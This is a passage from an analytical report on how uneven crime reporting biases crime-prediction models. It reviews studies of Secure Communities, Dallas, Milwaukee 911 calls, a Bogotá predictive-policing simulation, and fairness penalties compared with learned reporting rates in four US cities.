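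Gonçalves and colleagues, who first circulated their paper as *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety*, made use of the programme's slow start. Technical and resource limits meant that it reached counties at different times between October 2008 and January 2013, and the order had little to do with local crime rates. The researchers could therefore compare Hispanic people in counties that joined early with Hispanic people in the last quarter of counties to join, before the programme reached them. Their regression has the form

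outcome = β × (programme active) + county effect + month effect + error

where β is the effect over the first two years. It is a causal effect only if both sets of counties would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they roughly did beforehand.

The outcomes come from the restricted files of the National Crime Victimization Survey. The sample contained 28,500 Hispanic people, who described about 4,100 crimes. A crime counts as reported if the victim, not a witness, told the police. The ranges below are calculated from the published standard errors.

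| Hispanic respondents | Before | Change | 95% range of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victimised in a given month | 0.90% | +0.15 points | +0.02 to +0.28 |
| Share of crimes that victims reported | 33.0% | −9.4 points | −16.6 to −2.3 |
| Victimised and reported it, in a given month | 0.31% | −0.005 points | −0.07 to +0.06 |

Among non-Hispanic respondents, none of the three outcomes changed significantly.

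### What a model would have learned

If the police had recorded every crime that victims reported, a model trained on their records would have put the monthly risk at about 0.31% for both Hispanic and non-Hispanic people, before and after the programme began. A demographic parity penalty would have had no gap to reduce. But the true risk for Hispanic people had risen to about 1.05%, a fifth higher than the 0.87% for everyone else.

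The correction factor for Hispanic victims would have needed to rise from 3.0 to 4.2, while the factor for other victims stayed at about 2.9. A developer who measured both just before the programme would have found them nearly equal and might reasonably have decided not to correct by group.

These estimates are imprecise, and the range for reported crime runs from a fall of almost a quarter to a rise of a fifth. They are also slightly inconsistent. The reporting rate multiplied by the victimisation rate should equal the rate of reported crime, but 23.6% of 1.05% is 0.25%, not 0.31%. If reported crime stayed level while victimisation rose as estimated, the reporting rate fell to about 28%, which is also within the margin of error. Earlier studies of police data, cited by Gonçalves and colleagues, also found no meaningful change in recorded crime. But those studies covered all victims together,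 and a change among Hispanic victims would be hard to detect in the totals.

Hispanic victims became 34% less likely to report property crimes, but their reporting of violent crimes did not fall significantly. A single new correction factor for all crimes against Hispanic victims would therefore have overcorrected for violent crimes and undercorrected for property crimes.

Frightened people might also have stopped answering the survey, which could make victimisation appear to rise if those who left had suffered fewer crimes. Gonçalves and colleagues found no significant fall in response, even in neighbourhoods with many Hispanic residents. They calculate that even if everyone who dropped out was Hispanic and had suffered no crime, the dropout would explain at most 26% of the rise in victimisation. The size of the rise is less certain for violence. Gonçalves and colleagues estimate an increase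 of 15%, too imprecise to be statistically significant, whereas Baumer and Xie found an increase of 86% using the same survey and a different model.

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that crime rose because victims reported less, which lowered an offender's chance of being caught. Groups of counties with larger falls in reporting had larger rises in victimisation. The Hispanic share of people arrested also fell slightly, although it should have risen if job losses among immigrants had caused the extra crime. The 2026 version of *Community Engagement and Public Safety* estimates that a 10% decline in reporting increases offending by 7.9%. Reported crime then becomes 0.9 × 1.079 = 0.97 of its former level. A large change in the reporting rate can thus barely change recorded crime, because the true crime rate moves in the opposite direction.

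### A looser policy in Dallas

The federal government suspended Secure Communities in November 2014 and, according to EconoFact's *Can Heightened Immigration Enforcement Increase Crime?* (2025), restored it in January 2017. In between, it ran the Priority Enforcement Program, under which ICE focused on people convicted of serious crimes and stopped seeking to detain people for immigration offences alone.

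Jácome (2022), in *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting*, studied Dallas, where police files give the ethnicity of the person who reports a crime. After the new programme began in July 2015, reports of serious crime by Hispanic residents rose by about 4% relative to reports by other residents of the same neighbourhoods, or about 1,200 additional reports in a year and a half. A model trained on these files would have learned this increase in reports as an increase in crime against Hispanic people.

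Jácome had no victimisation survey for Dallas, so could not observe how much crime actually occurred, and instead inferred a change in reporting by ruling out other causes. The programme did not soften the treatment of serious offenders, so it gave them no new reason to offend. The Hispanic share of suspects and arrested people stayed about the same, and neither census data nor school enrolment showed a sudden influx of Hispanic residents.

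The 4% increase is in the number of reports, not the share of crimes that victims reported, so it is not directly comparable with the fall of almost 30% under Secure Communities. Jácome notes that more reporting may deter offenders, leaving fewer crimes to report. If offenders in Dallas had responded as strongly as the 2026 estimate implies, a 4% rise in reports would mean that the reporting rate rose by about 20% and crime fell by 14%. Offenders may well have needed longer than 18 months to respond, so the reporting rate probably rose by between 4% and 20%.

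### The dispute over Milwaukee

Researchers who have only counts of calls or reports need to estimate how many there would have been without the event they are studying. Two teams analysed the same emergency calls in Milwaukee and reached opposite conclusions.

In October 2004, white off-duty police officers severely beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* broke the story on 6 February 2005. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, counted weekly 911 calls about crime in 596 small areas from March 2004 to December 2005. They extended the trend from before the story and compared it with a curve fitted to the weeks after. By this estimate, residents made roughly 110,000 calls in a year, about 22,200 (17%) fewer than expected. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the loss, and calls there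 stayed low for over a year. Calls about car accidents, which should not depend on trust in the police, did not fall.

*Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob, 2020) found that the result depended on an outlier in the final week of data, 47 weeks after the story. One week at the end of a series can greatly change the shape of a fitted curve. Without that week, the same models showed no statistically significant effect on calls about all crime or about violence. Analyses limited to the weeks around the story also showed no decline in either Black or white neighbourhoods.

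Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, agreed that the outlier needed scrutiny and excluded it from the analysis. They noted that the story appeared in February, when crime is at its lowest. Recorded crime then rose as the weather warmed, but calls stayed fairly flat, so calls per crime must have fallen. When they added weekly temperature to the model, the decline in calls was again significant, but calls now returned to expected levels within a few months.

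The reply weakens Zoorob's argument from the raw counts, because the number of calls can stay flat while the reporting rate falls if crime is rising. But the researchers added temperature to their model only after seeing the objection, and the new model no longer supports their original finding that the effect lasted more than a year. Both the original study and the reply also use recorded crime as a proxy for true crime, even though recorded crime depends on people calling the police. The evidence supports a temporary fall in reporting at most. A developer in Milwaukee in 2005 could have defended either leaving the correction factor unchanged or raising it by a fifth.

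One solution is to measure events in a way that does not depend on anyone calling the police. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang, Bencsik and colleagues compared 911 calls with gunshots in 13 cities after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Gunshots rose sharply while calls fell. City Journal objected that the ratio of calls to shots might have fallen because policing declined, not because trust did. If officers withdrew and gunfire rose as a result, the ratio would fall even if people called about other matters as often as before. Ang and colleagues also cite national survey data in which victims became less likely to report crimes because they mistrusted the police, which is harder to explain by a decline in policing.

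### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Nearly three quarters of U.S. Latinos said they had seen or heard of immigration arrests or raids in their area within six months (Copeland, 2026, *74% of U.S. Latinos Say They've Seen or Heard About ICE Activity*). Most of the evidence on how such visible enforcement affects reporting comes from call counts, which have the same weakness here as in Milwaukee.

In Little Village, home to Chicago's largest Mexican American population, 911 calls fell by more than 21% in the two months after a federal operation began, according to Firehouse's *9-1-1 Calls in Chicago Drop with Boost in ICE Patrols* (2025). Community leaders said that crime had fallen sharply too. A 10% fall in crime would mean that residents called about 12% less often per crime, while a 21% fall would mean that their rate of calling had not changed.

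In late June and early July 2025, weeks after a campaign of raids began in Los Angeles, calls to the city's police were still about 5% below the previous year's level. The Denver Gazette (2025) reported that the drop was smaller in the nine police districts with Latino majorities, which would be surprising if fear of deportation were the main cause. However, calls about domestic violence in those districts stayed low for weeks. Los Angeles recorded 22,000 fewer crimes in 2025, but the American Communities Project notes that the decline began before the National Guard arrived that summer.

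In a survey of Minneapolis and St Paul, about 40% of residents said they would be less likely to seek help from the authorities after a large federal operation there in 2026, The Latin Times reported. Such answers are a poor guide to what people do. Desmond and colleagues cite an older survey in which only 35% of Black respondents expected the police to take a burglary complaint seriously, compared with 60% of white respondents, yet over 90% of Black respondents said they would still call.

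None of this measures the share of crimes against Hispanic people that the police learned of in 2025 and 2026. Until the national survey publishes new reporting rates, anyone who applies the 2024 rate to current records assumes that the raids did not change it.

### When the model's own use changes reporting

A correction factor can also go out of date because of the model that relies on it. Suppose a city uses its burglary model to direct patrols, and residents of district B respond as Hispanic victims did to Secure Communities. Their reporting rate falls by 30%, from 0.3 to 0.21. The estimated burglary rate is then

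true rate × new reporting rate / old reporting rate

B still has 2,000 burglaries, but the database now contains 420 instead of 600. Applying the old correction factor gives an estimate of 1,400, so the city concludes that its patrols have cut burglary by 30%. The old factor also puts the classifier's false positive rate at 0.142 in B and 0.10 in A, although the true rate is 0.10 in both. This false gap of 4.2 percentage points is almost as large as the 4.4-point gap in the uncorrected records. An equalised odds penalty would act on it in B, where residents had just lost confidence in the police. Patrols may also distort arrest records more directly.

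If the city instead wins people's trust, the error reverses. *Re-analyzing the results of a community policing study* (2024) describes the work of researchers who argue that community policing has looked ineffective partly because it encourages people to report crimes. They call this crime reporting sensitivity bias, and they reached a more favourable conclusion when they reanalysed an earlier study with it in mind. A model retrained on such records would send even more patrols to the places where trust had improved.

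Developers can simulate changes in reporting before deployment. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which models crime policy in Bolivia, makes the chance of a report depend on trust in institutions and on witness protection, and tracks reports separately from crimes. A rise in reports therefore doesn't automatically count as a rise in crime, but developers still need data to estimate how strongly reporting responds.

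### How many interviews, and how soon

To detect a change in the reporting rate from c₁ to c₂, a developer can run one survey before deployment and another after it. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, each survey must find about

7.85 × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₁ − c₂)²

crimes against the group in question. In the Secure Communities sample, six months of one Hispanic person's life yielded a crime about once in 16 cases, which gives the number of people to interview.

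| Change in reporting rate | Crimes needed per survey | People to interview per survey |
|---|---|---|
| 33% to 23.6% | 350 | 5,600 |
| 33% to 28% | 1,330 | 21,000 |
| 33% to 30% | 3,760 | 60,000 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume a simple random sample and combine all crimes. Estimating a separate rate for burglary would require many more interviews. The numbers also assume that nothing else altered reporting between the two surveys. Comparing places with and without the policy, as Gonçalves and colleagues did, avoids that assumption but is less precise. With 4,100 crimes in their data, the standard error was 3.7 points, so even a real fall of 9.4 points had only about a 73% chance of reaching significance. Detecting a fall of 5 points with the same design would require data on around 17,000 crimes against Hispanic respondents, or more than 20 years of interviews at the same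 pace.

Delay is another obstacle, because a survey cannot cover the first six months of deployment until they are over, and the national survey's results take much longer. If reporting recovers within a few months, as the reply on Milwaukee suggests, the results may describe a dip that has already passed. The national survey's response rate has also fallen far below the 77% of households in the period Gonçalves and colleagues studied, so a new study could not dismiss the effect of refusals as easily.

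A city can make a change in reporting easier to detect by introducing the model one district at a time, in an order unrelated to crime, and surveying all districts throughout. Districts that do not have the model yet would show how reporting was changing without it, as the counties where Secure Communities started later did for that program. Until the survey results arrive, the sensitivity analysis should include reporting rates well below the last measured one for any group with reason to fear how the model is used.

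## Hot-spot prediction in Bogotá: dividing by a known reporting rate

Companies that sell crime-prediction software have defended it by saying that it is trained on victims' reports, which can come from anywhere, instead of arrests, which depend on where officers patrol. Brian MacDonald, chief executive of the American company PredPol, made this argument in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021): "We use crime data as reported to the police by the victims themselves." PredPol's software marks small squares on a map where it expects crime during the next shift. The Markup analysed 5.9 million of these predictions for 38 police agencies and found more of them in areas with fewer white residents. Experts and police told the reporters that the data included incidents reported by officers, so MacDonald's description was incomplete.

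Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), had answered the same argument five years earlier in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). Lum wrote that reports from the public are uneven too, and that anyone who expects excluding arrest data to remove the bias has to believe that police know about crime equally well everywhere.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested the argument in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, that used no arrest data. They also tried to correct the predictions by dividing them by each district's reporting rate. Unlike any real police force, they knew these rates exactly, because they had set them in the simulation.

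### Six years of simulated crime

The rates come from a survey that Bogotá's chamber of commerce runs twice a year. About 10,000 people in the city's 19 urban districts say whether they have suffered a crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% in Suba to 18% in Usaquén. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% in Usaquén to 33% in Antonio Nariño and Usme. Police in Usaquén would therefore have heard from 2.3% of residents (18% × 13%), compared with 3.6% in Kennedy, where 13% of residents had been victims.

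Akpinar and colleagues simulated 2,190 days of crime in three steps.

1. They generated a large number of candidate crimes that clustered in space and time, around 14 centres spread over the city.
2. In each district, they randomly kept enough candidates to match its population and victimisation rate, on the assumption that nobody suffers more than one crime in half a year. These were the true crimes.
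3. They then kept each true crime with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. These were the reported crimes.

The simulation divides all populations by 40 to save computing time. It sets a constant reporting rate within each district, so it meets the assumption needed to use a single correction factor per group.

### How the model predicts the next crime

PredPol's published method is a self-exciting point process, a type of model that seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It assumes that some crimes occur independently and that each crime can set off others nearby soon afterwards, as when a burglar returns to the same street or one gang retaliates against another. The expected rate of crime at location (x, y) and time t is

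λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tₖ, x − xₖ, y − yₖ)

where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier crimes k. The function g is how much an earlier crime adds to the rate. In the Bogotá model it is

g(t, x, y) = θω × exp(−ωt) × exp(−x²/2σₓ²) × exp(−y²/2σᵧ²)

The parameter θ sets the strength of the effect, ω how quickly it fades, and the two σs how far it spreads.

The records do not show which crimes set off which others, so the expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates the probabilities. Suppose the expected rate at the time and place of a burglary was 0.4 a day, of which 0.3 was background and 0.1 came from another burglary two days earlier. The algorithm gives the new burglary a 75% chance of being a background crime and a 25% chance of having been set off by the earlier one. It then re-estimates the model's parameters using these probabilities as weights, recalculates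 the probabilities, and repeats this until the estimates barely change.

Akpinar and colleagues discarded the first 500 days, in which the simulated process was still settling, and trained the model on the next 1,500. They then predicted crime for 189 days, adding each day's crimes to the data before predicting the next. They divided the city into 1 km by 1 km cells, added up the predicted rate over each cell, and marked the 50 highest cells, about 5.7% of the city's area, as the day's hot spots. They repeated all of this 50 times with new simulated crimes. Because the model they fitted closely resembled the process that generated the crimes, almost any error that appeared only with reported crimes must have come from the missing reports.

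### What the missing reports did

A model trained on all crimes, reported or not, predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model trained on reported crimes predicted only 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén but 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% of victims report the crime. Kennedy is large, so this meant 3.3 surplus hot spots a day. Antonio Nariño is much smaller and had a surplus of only 0.64 a day, but on days when it had no true hot spot, the model trained on reported crimes was more than three times as likely to predict one there as the model trained on all crimes.

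For each district and day, Akpinar and colleagues also recorded the lowest true crime rate among the cells that the model marked as hot spots. If the model treated districts alike, this threshold would be roughly the same everywhere. When the model was trained on all crimes, the threshold averaged about 0.5 crimes a day across the districts that regularly had hot spots, but when it was trained only on reported crimes, the average differed from district to district.

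| District | Reporting rate | Average threshold (true crimes per cell per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |

A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. The difference in reporting rates alone would produce a ratio of about 1.9. Chance may account for some of the rest, because the threshold depends on the marked cell with the least crime each day. The model marked about half of Kennedy's cells on an average day, so it had many opportunities to include one with little crime.

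The results were similar with a much simpler model, a moving average of past crimes in each cell that gives recent days more weight. A police force could not have avoided the problem by choosing the simpler method, because reports were missing from the data for both models.

The errors did not follow wealth either. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts, and Akpinar and colleagues suggest that its victims report little partly because burglary and theft make up more of its crime. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a below-average reporting rate, at 17%. The districts with too many hot spots ranged from middle class to working class. A developer who corrected only for under-reporting in poor districts would have left Usaquén with a fifth of its hot spots.

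How much residents lose when the software overlooks their area depends on whether police patrols reduce crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no evidence of reduced crime in the predicted locations. Another in Pittsburgh reported that serious violence fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones.

### Dividing by the reporting rate

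To correct the predictions, Akpinar and colleagues divided each cell's predicted crime by its district's reporting rate, then chose the top 50 cells again. In the districts they show, the average number of hot spots was then at least as close to the all-crime model's number as it had been before the correction.

The correction did not improve the thresholds as consistently. In Usaquén the average threshold fell visibly below the all-crime model's, so the corrected model was marking cells with too little crime as hot spots. In Engativá the correction appeared to move the threshold further from the all-crime model's. The corrected model often predicted about the right number of hot spots in a district but put them in the wrong cells.

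Two cells in Usaquén show how this can happen. Suppose 100 crimes occur in cell X and 80 in cell Y, and victims in both have a 13% chance of reporting. On average the police would hear of 13 crimes in X and about 10 in Y, but the actual numbers vary by chance. Suppose they hear of 10 in X and 13 in Y. Dividing by 0.13 gives

- X: 10 / 0.13 = 77 crimes, when there were 100
- Y: 13 / 0.13 = 100 crimes, when there were 80

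The estimated total of 177 is close to the true 180, but a city with one spare patrol would send it to the wrong cell. With these numbers, Y has more reports than X about a quarter of the time. If the reporting rate were 33%, as in Antonio Nariño, this would happen about 13% of the time. Dividing both cells' counts by the same number cannot change which ranks higher, so the correction fixes none of these mistakes within a district.

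The correction can also create mistakes between districts. Suppose a cell needs an estimate of at least 80 crimes to become a hot spot, and a quiet cell has 50. In Usaquén, the quiet cell needs only 11 reports to reach that estimate, which happens about 5% of the time. In Antonio Nariño, it needs 27, which happens about 0.2% of the time. After the correction, quiet cells therefore become hot spots by chance much more often in the districts that report least. The factor (1 − c)/c measured the same loss of precision in the burglary example, and this loss would explain why Usaquén's threshold fell too low.

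A fairness penalty on the number of hot spots per district would not detect any of this. The correction already makes those numbers about right, so the penalty has little left to reduce, even if patrols are passing the wrong houses within a district.

Chance errors shrink as data accumulate. With ten times as many crimes in both cells, Y would have more reports than X only about 3% of the time. Dividing the populations by 40 made chance errors in the simulation about six times as large relative to the number of crimes, but they would be about as large in the real city for software that uses squares as small as PredPol's. Those squares are 500 feet on each side, so about 43 of them fit into one simulated cell, and each would have about as few crimes as a cell had in the simulation.

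### Reporting rates for single cells

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that recovering the true pattern would require a reporting rate for every cell, and hence separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. In their simulation, even that would not be enough. Every cell in a district has the same underlying reporting rate, so a perfect survey of people's willingness to report would give 13% for both X and Y. The estimates are wrong because victims happened to report 10% of crimes in X and 16% in Y, a difference that only a count of the crimes themselves could reveal.

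In a real city, reporting rates would also differ within districts. Usaquén, for example, contains poorer neighbourhoods such as El Codito alongside its wealthy ones. If victims consistently reported 10% of the 100 crimes in X and 20% of the 80 in Y, the police would hear of 10 and 16. Dividing by the district's overall rate of 14.4% would give 69 and 111, which wrongly ranks Y above X, and more years of data would only make that order more certain. Finer surveys or small-area estimates would help. The simulation does not include this variation within districts, so the correction would probably do worse in practice.

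The simulation also treats the district reporting rates as more certain than they are. About an eighth of the survey's respondents had been victims, or roughly 65 per district if the sample was spread evenly. The standard error of a district's reporting rate would then be about 5 percentage points. The published rates have a standard deviation of 6 points across districts, so sampling error could account for most of the differences between them. If a police force divided by these rates, part of the correction would reflect sampling error rather than real differences in reporting.

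Riascos Villegas, Ñungo and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events*, propose estimating the rate of each cell in Bogotá from police visits. Every day, officers visit up to 10% of the cells and count all the crimes there, while the city learns about the other cells only from reports. Comparing the two kinds of count gives the cell's reporting rate. To choose which cells to visit, the algorithm ranks them by

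estimated crime rate + √(3 ln t / 2T)

where t is the number of days so far and T is the number of visits to that cell. The second term is large for cells that officers have seldom visited, so the algorithm keeps checking places that looked quiet before.

In one test, Riascos Villegas and colleagues combined police records with emergency calls and treated the result as the true number of crimes. After 1,000 rounds, the estimated reporting rate was within 0.2 of the correct value in almost every cell. That margin is still wide, because if the true rate is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.2, the corrected crime count is 50% too high.

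The method also assumes that officers see every crime in the cells they visit. The researchers call this implausible, but say the total number of crimes is not identified without it. An officer on the street will not see an assault inside a flat, and heavy policing may discourage victims from reporting. The method therefore estimates only the crimes that police could observe. If hidden crime is more common in some areas than others, the estimates will have much the same bias as official statistics.

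### Where victims live and where crimes happen

Bogotá's survey gives reporting rates for the districts where victims live, but a patrol model needs them for the places where crimes happen. Akpinar and colleagues treat the two as the same in their simulation, and acknowledge that the difference would be an obstacle to using the survey in practice.

*Estimating Crime in Place* (Cernat, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) studied a Barcelona survey that asks victims for the street where each crime took place. In the 2019 round, more than 60% of the crimes happened outside the victim's own neighbourhood, and they were concentrated in the city centre. None of the eight major victimisation surveys that the paper also examined asks for the address or neighbourhood of a crime.

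Brunton-Smith, Cernat and colleagues (2023) report in *Measuring crime in place* that 71% of the household and vehicle crimes in the Barcelona data occurred in the victim's area of residence, compared with 54% of violent crimes and 31% of thefts of personal property. Using the victim's address overestimated crime in some residential areas outside the centre. A residence-based reporting rate is therefore most defensible for burglary and least for pickpocketing.

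Suppose residents of a central district report 33% of the crimes they suffer, but 80% of the district's victims are visitors, who report 15%. The district's overall reporting rate is then 0.2 × 33% + 0.8 × 15% = 18.6%. A developer who divides the number of reported crimes by the residents' 33% will estimate 56% of the crime that took place.

Riascos Villegas and colleagues make the same assumption about residence, and argue that it may be tolerable because Bogotá's districts are large. The districts average more than 400,000 residents, compared with about 23,000 in Barcelona's neighbourhoods, so more of a resident's life takes place inside them. But larger districts also contain more cells with different reporting rates, so a developer who uses larger areas to reduce the error from the residence assumption will increase the error from applying one reporting rate to a whole district.

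A survey can avoid this trade-off by asking where the crime happened. In Barcelona, estimates based on location were about as reliable as those based on residence, and they matched police records more closely. The closer match is weaker evidence than it seems, because police records are what a developer is trying to correct. A city that asked enough people about location could still calculate reporting rates for the places it patrols.

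The Bogotá simulation also holds reporting rates fixed, although police presence might change them, and assumes that patrols do not deter crime. If they did, reports from a patrolled hot spot would fall, and the prediction model might then send officers elsewhere and let crime return. Akpinar and colleagues call for a model that covers crime, reporting and police deployment together.

### One reporting rate for all of Baltimore

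*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* simulates patrols, but it keeps each recorded crime as "reported" with the same probability, 0.4, in every neighbourhood. This figure is an average of national reporting rates, weighted by how often each type of crime appeared in the city's records.

Patrols also find crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so k officers detect it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The software places the next day's officers using the detected crimes and, in half of the settings, the reported ones too. The simulation runs for 300 days from January 2019, with 40 or 400 officers and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. These options give eight settings, and the researchers ran each one 20 times.

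The study compared PredPol's method with traditional hot-spot policing, which it represented by smoothing past crimes over a map, using either the last month of crimes or at least a year. On average over the 300 days, PredPol's patrols detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five settings, they also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of officers. But PredPol's patrols became more unevenly distributed between neighbourhoods in all eight settings, and by the last day the long-history version of hot-spot policing was the most accurate in six. Over time, PredPol shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, and towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used data on all crimes.

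These results show how the methods respond to the same records and what feedback arises when patrols generate their own data. They can't reveal the bias found in Bogotá, because under a uniform reporting rate no neighbourhood's crime is under-counted relative to another's, except by chance.

Suppose two Baltimore neighbourhoods match the districts in the opening example, with 1,000 crimes each, of which the police record 600 and 300. The simulation treats the recorded crimes as all the crimes and counts about 240 and 120 of them as reported. Software that allocates officers in proportion to reports sends two thirds of them to the first neighbourhood. The study's main test of proportional treatment divides a neighbourhood's share of officers by its share of crime. With recorded crime, the ratio is 1 for both neighbourhoods, which is a perfect score. With true crime, the ratios are 1.33 and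 0.67, so the second neighbourhood gets half as many officers per crime as the first.

The researchers could not have taken neighbourhood reporting rates from the national survey, but a sensitivity analysis could show how large a difference in reporting would reverse the drift towards white neighbourhoods.

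## Crime prediction in four US cities: a fairness penalty compared with a learned reporting rate

The Bogotá researchers could divide by the right reporting rates because they had chosen those rates themselves. Few cities know the reporting rates for their neighbourhoods, so Wu and Frias-Martinez tried to infer them from crime records and census data. They also trained a model with a fairness penalty on the same data, from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago. Their study is one of the few direct comparisons of the two approaches. It began as a chapter of Wu's doctoral dissertation, *Fair Urban Crime Prediction with Human Mobility Big Data* (2021), which gives more detail.

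### Three versions of one model

Every version predicts which of the cities' 1,329 census tracts will have at least one recorded crime the next day. The inputs are the number of recorded crimes on each of the past 14 days, ten daily mobile-phone measures of movement in and out of the tract, and the day of the week. The neural network processes each tract together with its eight nearest neighbours. There are separate models for property crime (arson, burglary, theft and vehicle theft) and violent crime (aggravated assault, rape, murder and robbery). Wu trained each model on seven months of data and tested it on the month after, for every month from August to December 2020.

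The baseline takes the records as they are. The penalised version adds a term for the gap in predicted crime per head between minority and white residents:

penalty = | Σ sᵢmᵢ / Σ pᵢmᵢ − Σ sᵢwᵢ / Σ pᵢwᵢ | / Σ Sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the predicted number of recorded crimes in tract i, Sᵢ is the actual number, pᵢ is the population, and mᵢ and wᵢ are the minority and white shares of that population. Suppose a city has two tracts of 4,000 people. One is 75% minority and has 3 predicted crimes, and the other is 25% minority and has 1. Minority residents are associated with 2.5 crimes and white residents with 1.5. Each group has 4,000 members, so the gap is 0.25 crimes per 1,000 people. The penalty treats Black, Hispanic and Asian residents as one group, although the evaluation compares each of them with white residents separately, so the penalty can shrink while the gap between one of these groups and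 white residents grows.

The reporting-rate version splits the network into two branches and multiplies their outputs:

predicted recorded crime = predicted true crime × reporting rate

The crime branch uses the same inputs as the baseline. The reporting branch uses census data and outputs a number between 0 and 1. For property crime, it uses poverty and unemployment. For violent crime, it uses poverty, the shares of adults, never-married people, foreign-born residents and people who speak no English, the ratio of men to women, and the share of households headed by a woman with children. Training adjusts both branches until the product of their outputs matches the records as closely as possible. To make predictions, Wu and Frias-Martinez discard the reporting branch and flag every tract where predicted true crime is above the city's average.

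### Fairness scores

Wu and Frias-Martinez measured unfairness as the ratio between a minority group's score and the white score, minus 1, on four measures:

- the share of the group living in flagged tracts (demographic parity, which they call statistical parity)
- the false positive rate
- the false negative rate
- the number of group members in flagged tracts divided by the number in tracts with recorded crime

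Each type of crime has 48 settings, one for each combination of four cities, four measures and three minority groups. A model is considered fairer in a setting if it reduces unfairness by more than 5%. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Comparison | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty fairer than baseline | 28 of 48 (58%) | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Reporting-rate model fairer than baseline | 33 of 48 (69%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
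| Reporting-rate model fairer than penalty | 31 of 48 (65%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |

The reporting-rate model improved on the baseline more often than the penalty did, but for violent crime it beat the penalty in fewer than half of the settings. These differences are less reliable than they would be if the settings were independent. All 12 settings for a city come from the same predictions and share a white comparison group, so one odd result in Minneapolis could change several of them at once. Counting settings also treats a 6% reduction the same as a complete one.

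Two of the printed formulas add to the uncertainty. The text describes statistical parity as the share of a group living in flagged tracts, but the formula is

(true positives + false negatives) / total

which is the share living in tracts with recorded crime. No model could change that share, because it does not depend on the flags. The reporting-rate model supposedly improved it in 10 of 12 settings for property crime and 11 of 12 for violent crime, so the researchers almost certainly calculated the right quantity, with false positives in place of false negatives, and misprinted it.

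More worryingly, the test for improvement divides the new unfairness by the old and checks whether the result is below 0.95, without taking absolute values. If unfairness goes from 0.2 to −0.6, the ratio is −3 and the model passes, although the gap has tripled and changed direction. This may be another misprint, since Wu uses absolute values in a similar test earlier in the dissertation. If it is not, some of the 41 successes could be reversals.

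The comparison also depends on how heavily the developer weights the penalty. The penalty comes from FairST, a model for predicting demand for transport. *FairDRL-ST* (2025), which compares FairST with newer methods, shows that on one dataset a weight of 0.6 cut the gap in predictions per head from 25.9 to 3.4 and raised the average error from 4.54 to 4.85. Accuracy fell rapidly at higher weights. Wu and Frias-Martinez give one penalised result for each city and type of crime. A fairer comparison would adjust the weight until both models were equally accurate and then compare their gaps.

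### What the accuracy scores measure

Both methods reduce accuracy, which Wu and Frias-Martinez measure by the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags followed by a recorded crime) with recall (the share of tracts with recorded crime that the model flags). The last column of the table shows the F1 score for flagging every tract in a city every day. It is calculated from Wu's figures for the share of tracts with recorded crime, assuming those are daily averages, as their size suggests.

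| | Baseline | Penalty | Reporting-rate model | Flag every tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property, Baltimore | 0.405 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.383 |
| Property, Minneapolis | 0.543 | 0.538 | 0.444 | 0.561 |
| Property, Austin | 0.576 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.514 |
| Property, Chicago | 0.362 | 0.315 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Violent, Baltimore | 0.410 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.355 |
| Violent, Minneapolis | 0.331 | 0.213 | 0.287 | 0.213 |
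| Violent, Austin | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.098 |
| Violent, Chicago | 0.286 | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.203 |

For property crime, the fairness penalty reduced the score only slightly in every city except Chicago, while the reporting-rate model lost almost a fifth of its score in Minneapolis. For violent crime, the penalty reduced the score more than the reporting-rate model did in three cities, and in Austin the penalty more than halved the score.

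In Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago, the penalised model for violent crime did no better than flagging everything. A model that reaches the same score with fewer flags can still help police choose where to go, but flags with little connection to crime would also be expected to score this low. Random flags would pass most fairness tests too, since they fall on every group equally. Some of the penalty's 34 successes for violent crime may therefore reflect a model that no longer predicted much. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the reporting-rate model in Baltimore and Chicago.

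A baseline that left out the phone data and used only past crimes did nearly as well as the model that learned a reporting rate. Its average F1 score was 0.430 for property crime and 0.251 for violent crime, compared with 0.438 and 0.255 for the reporting-rate model. The reporting-rate model was fairer than the baseline in 28 of 48 settings for property crime and 26 of 48 for violent crime.

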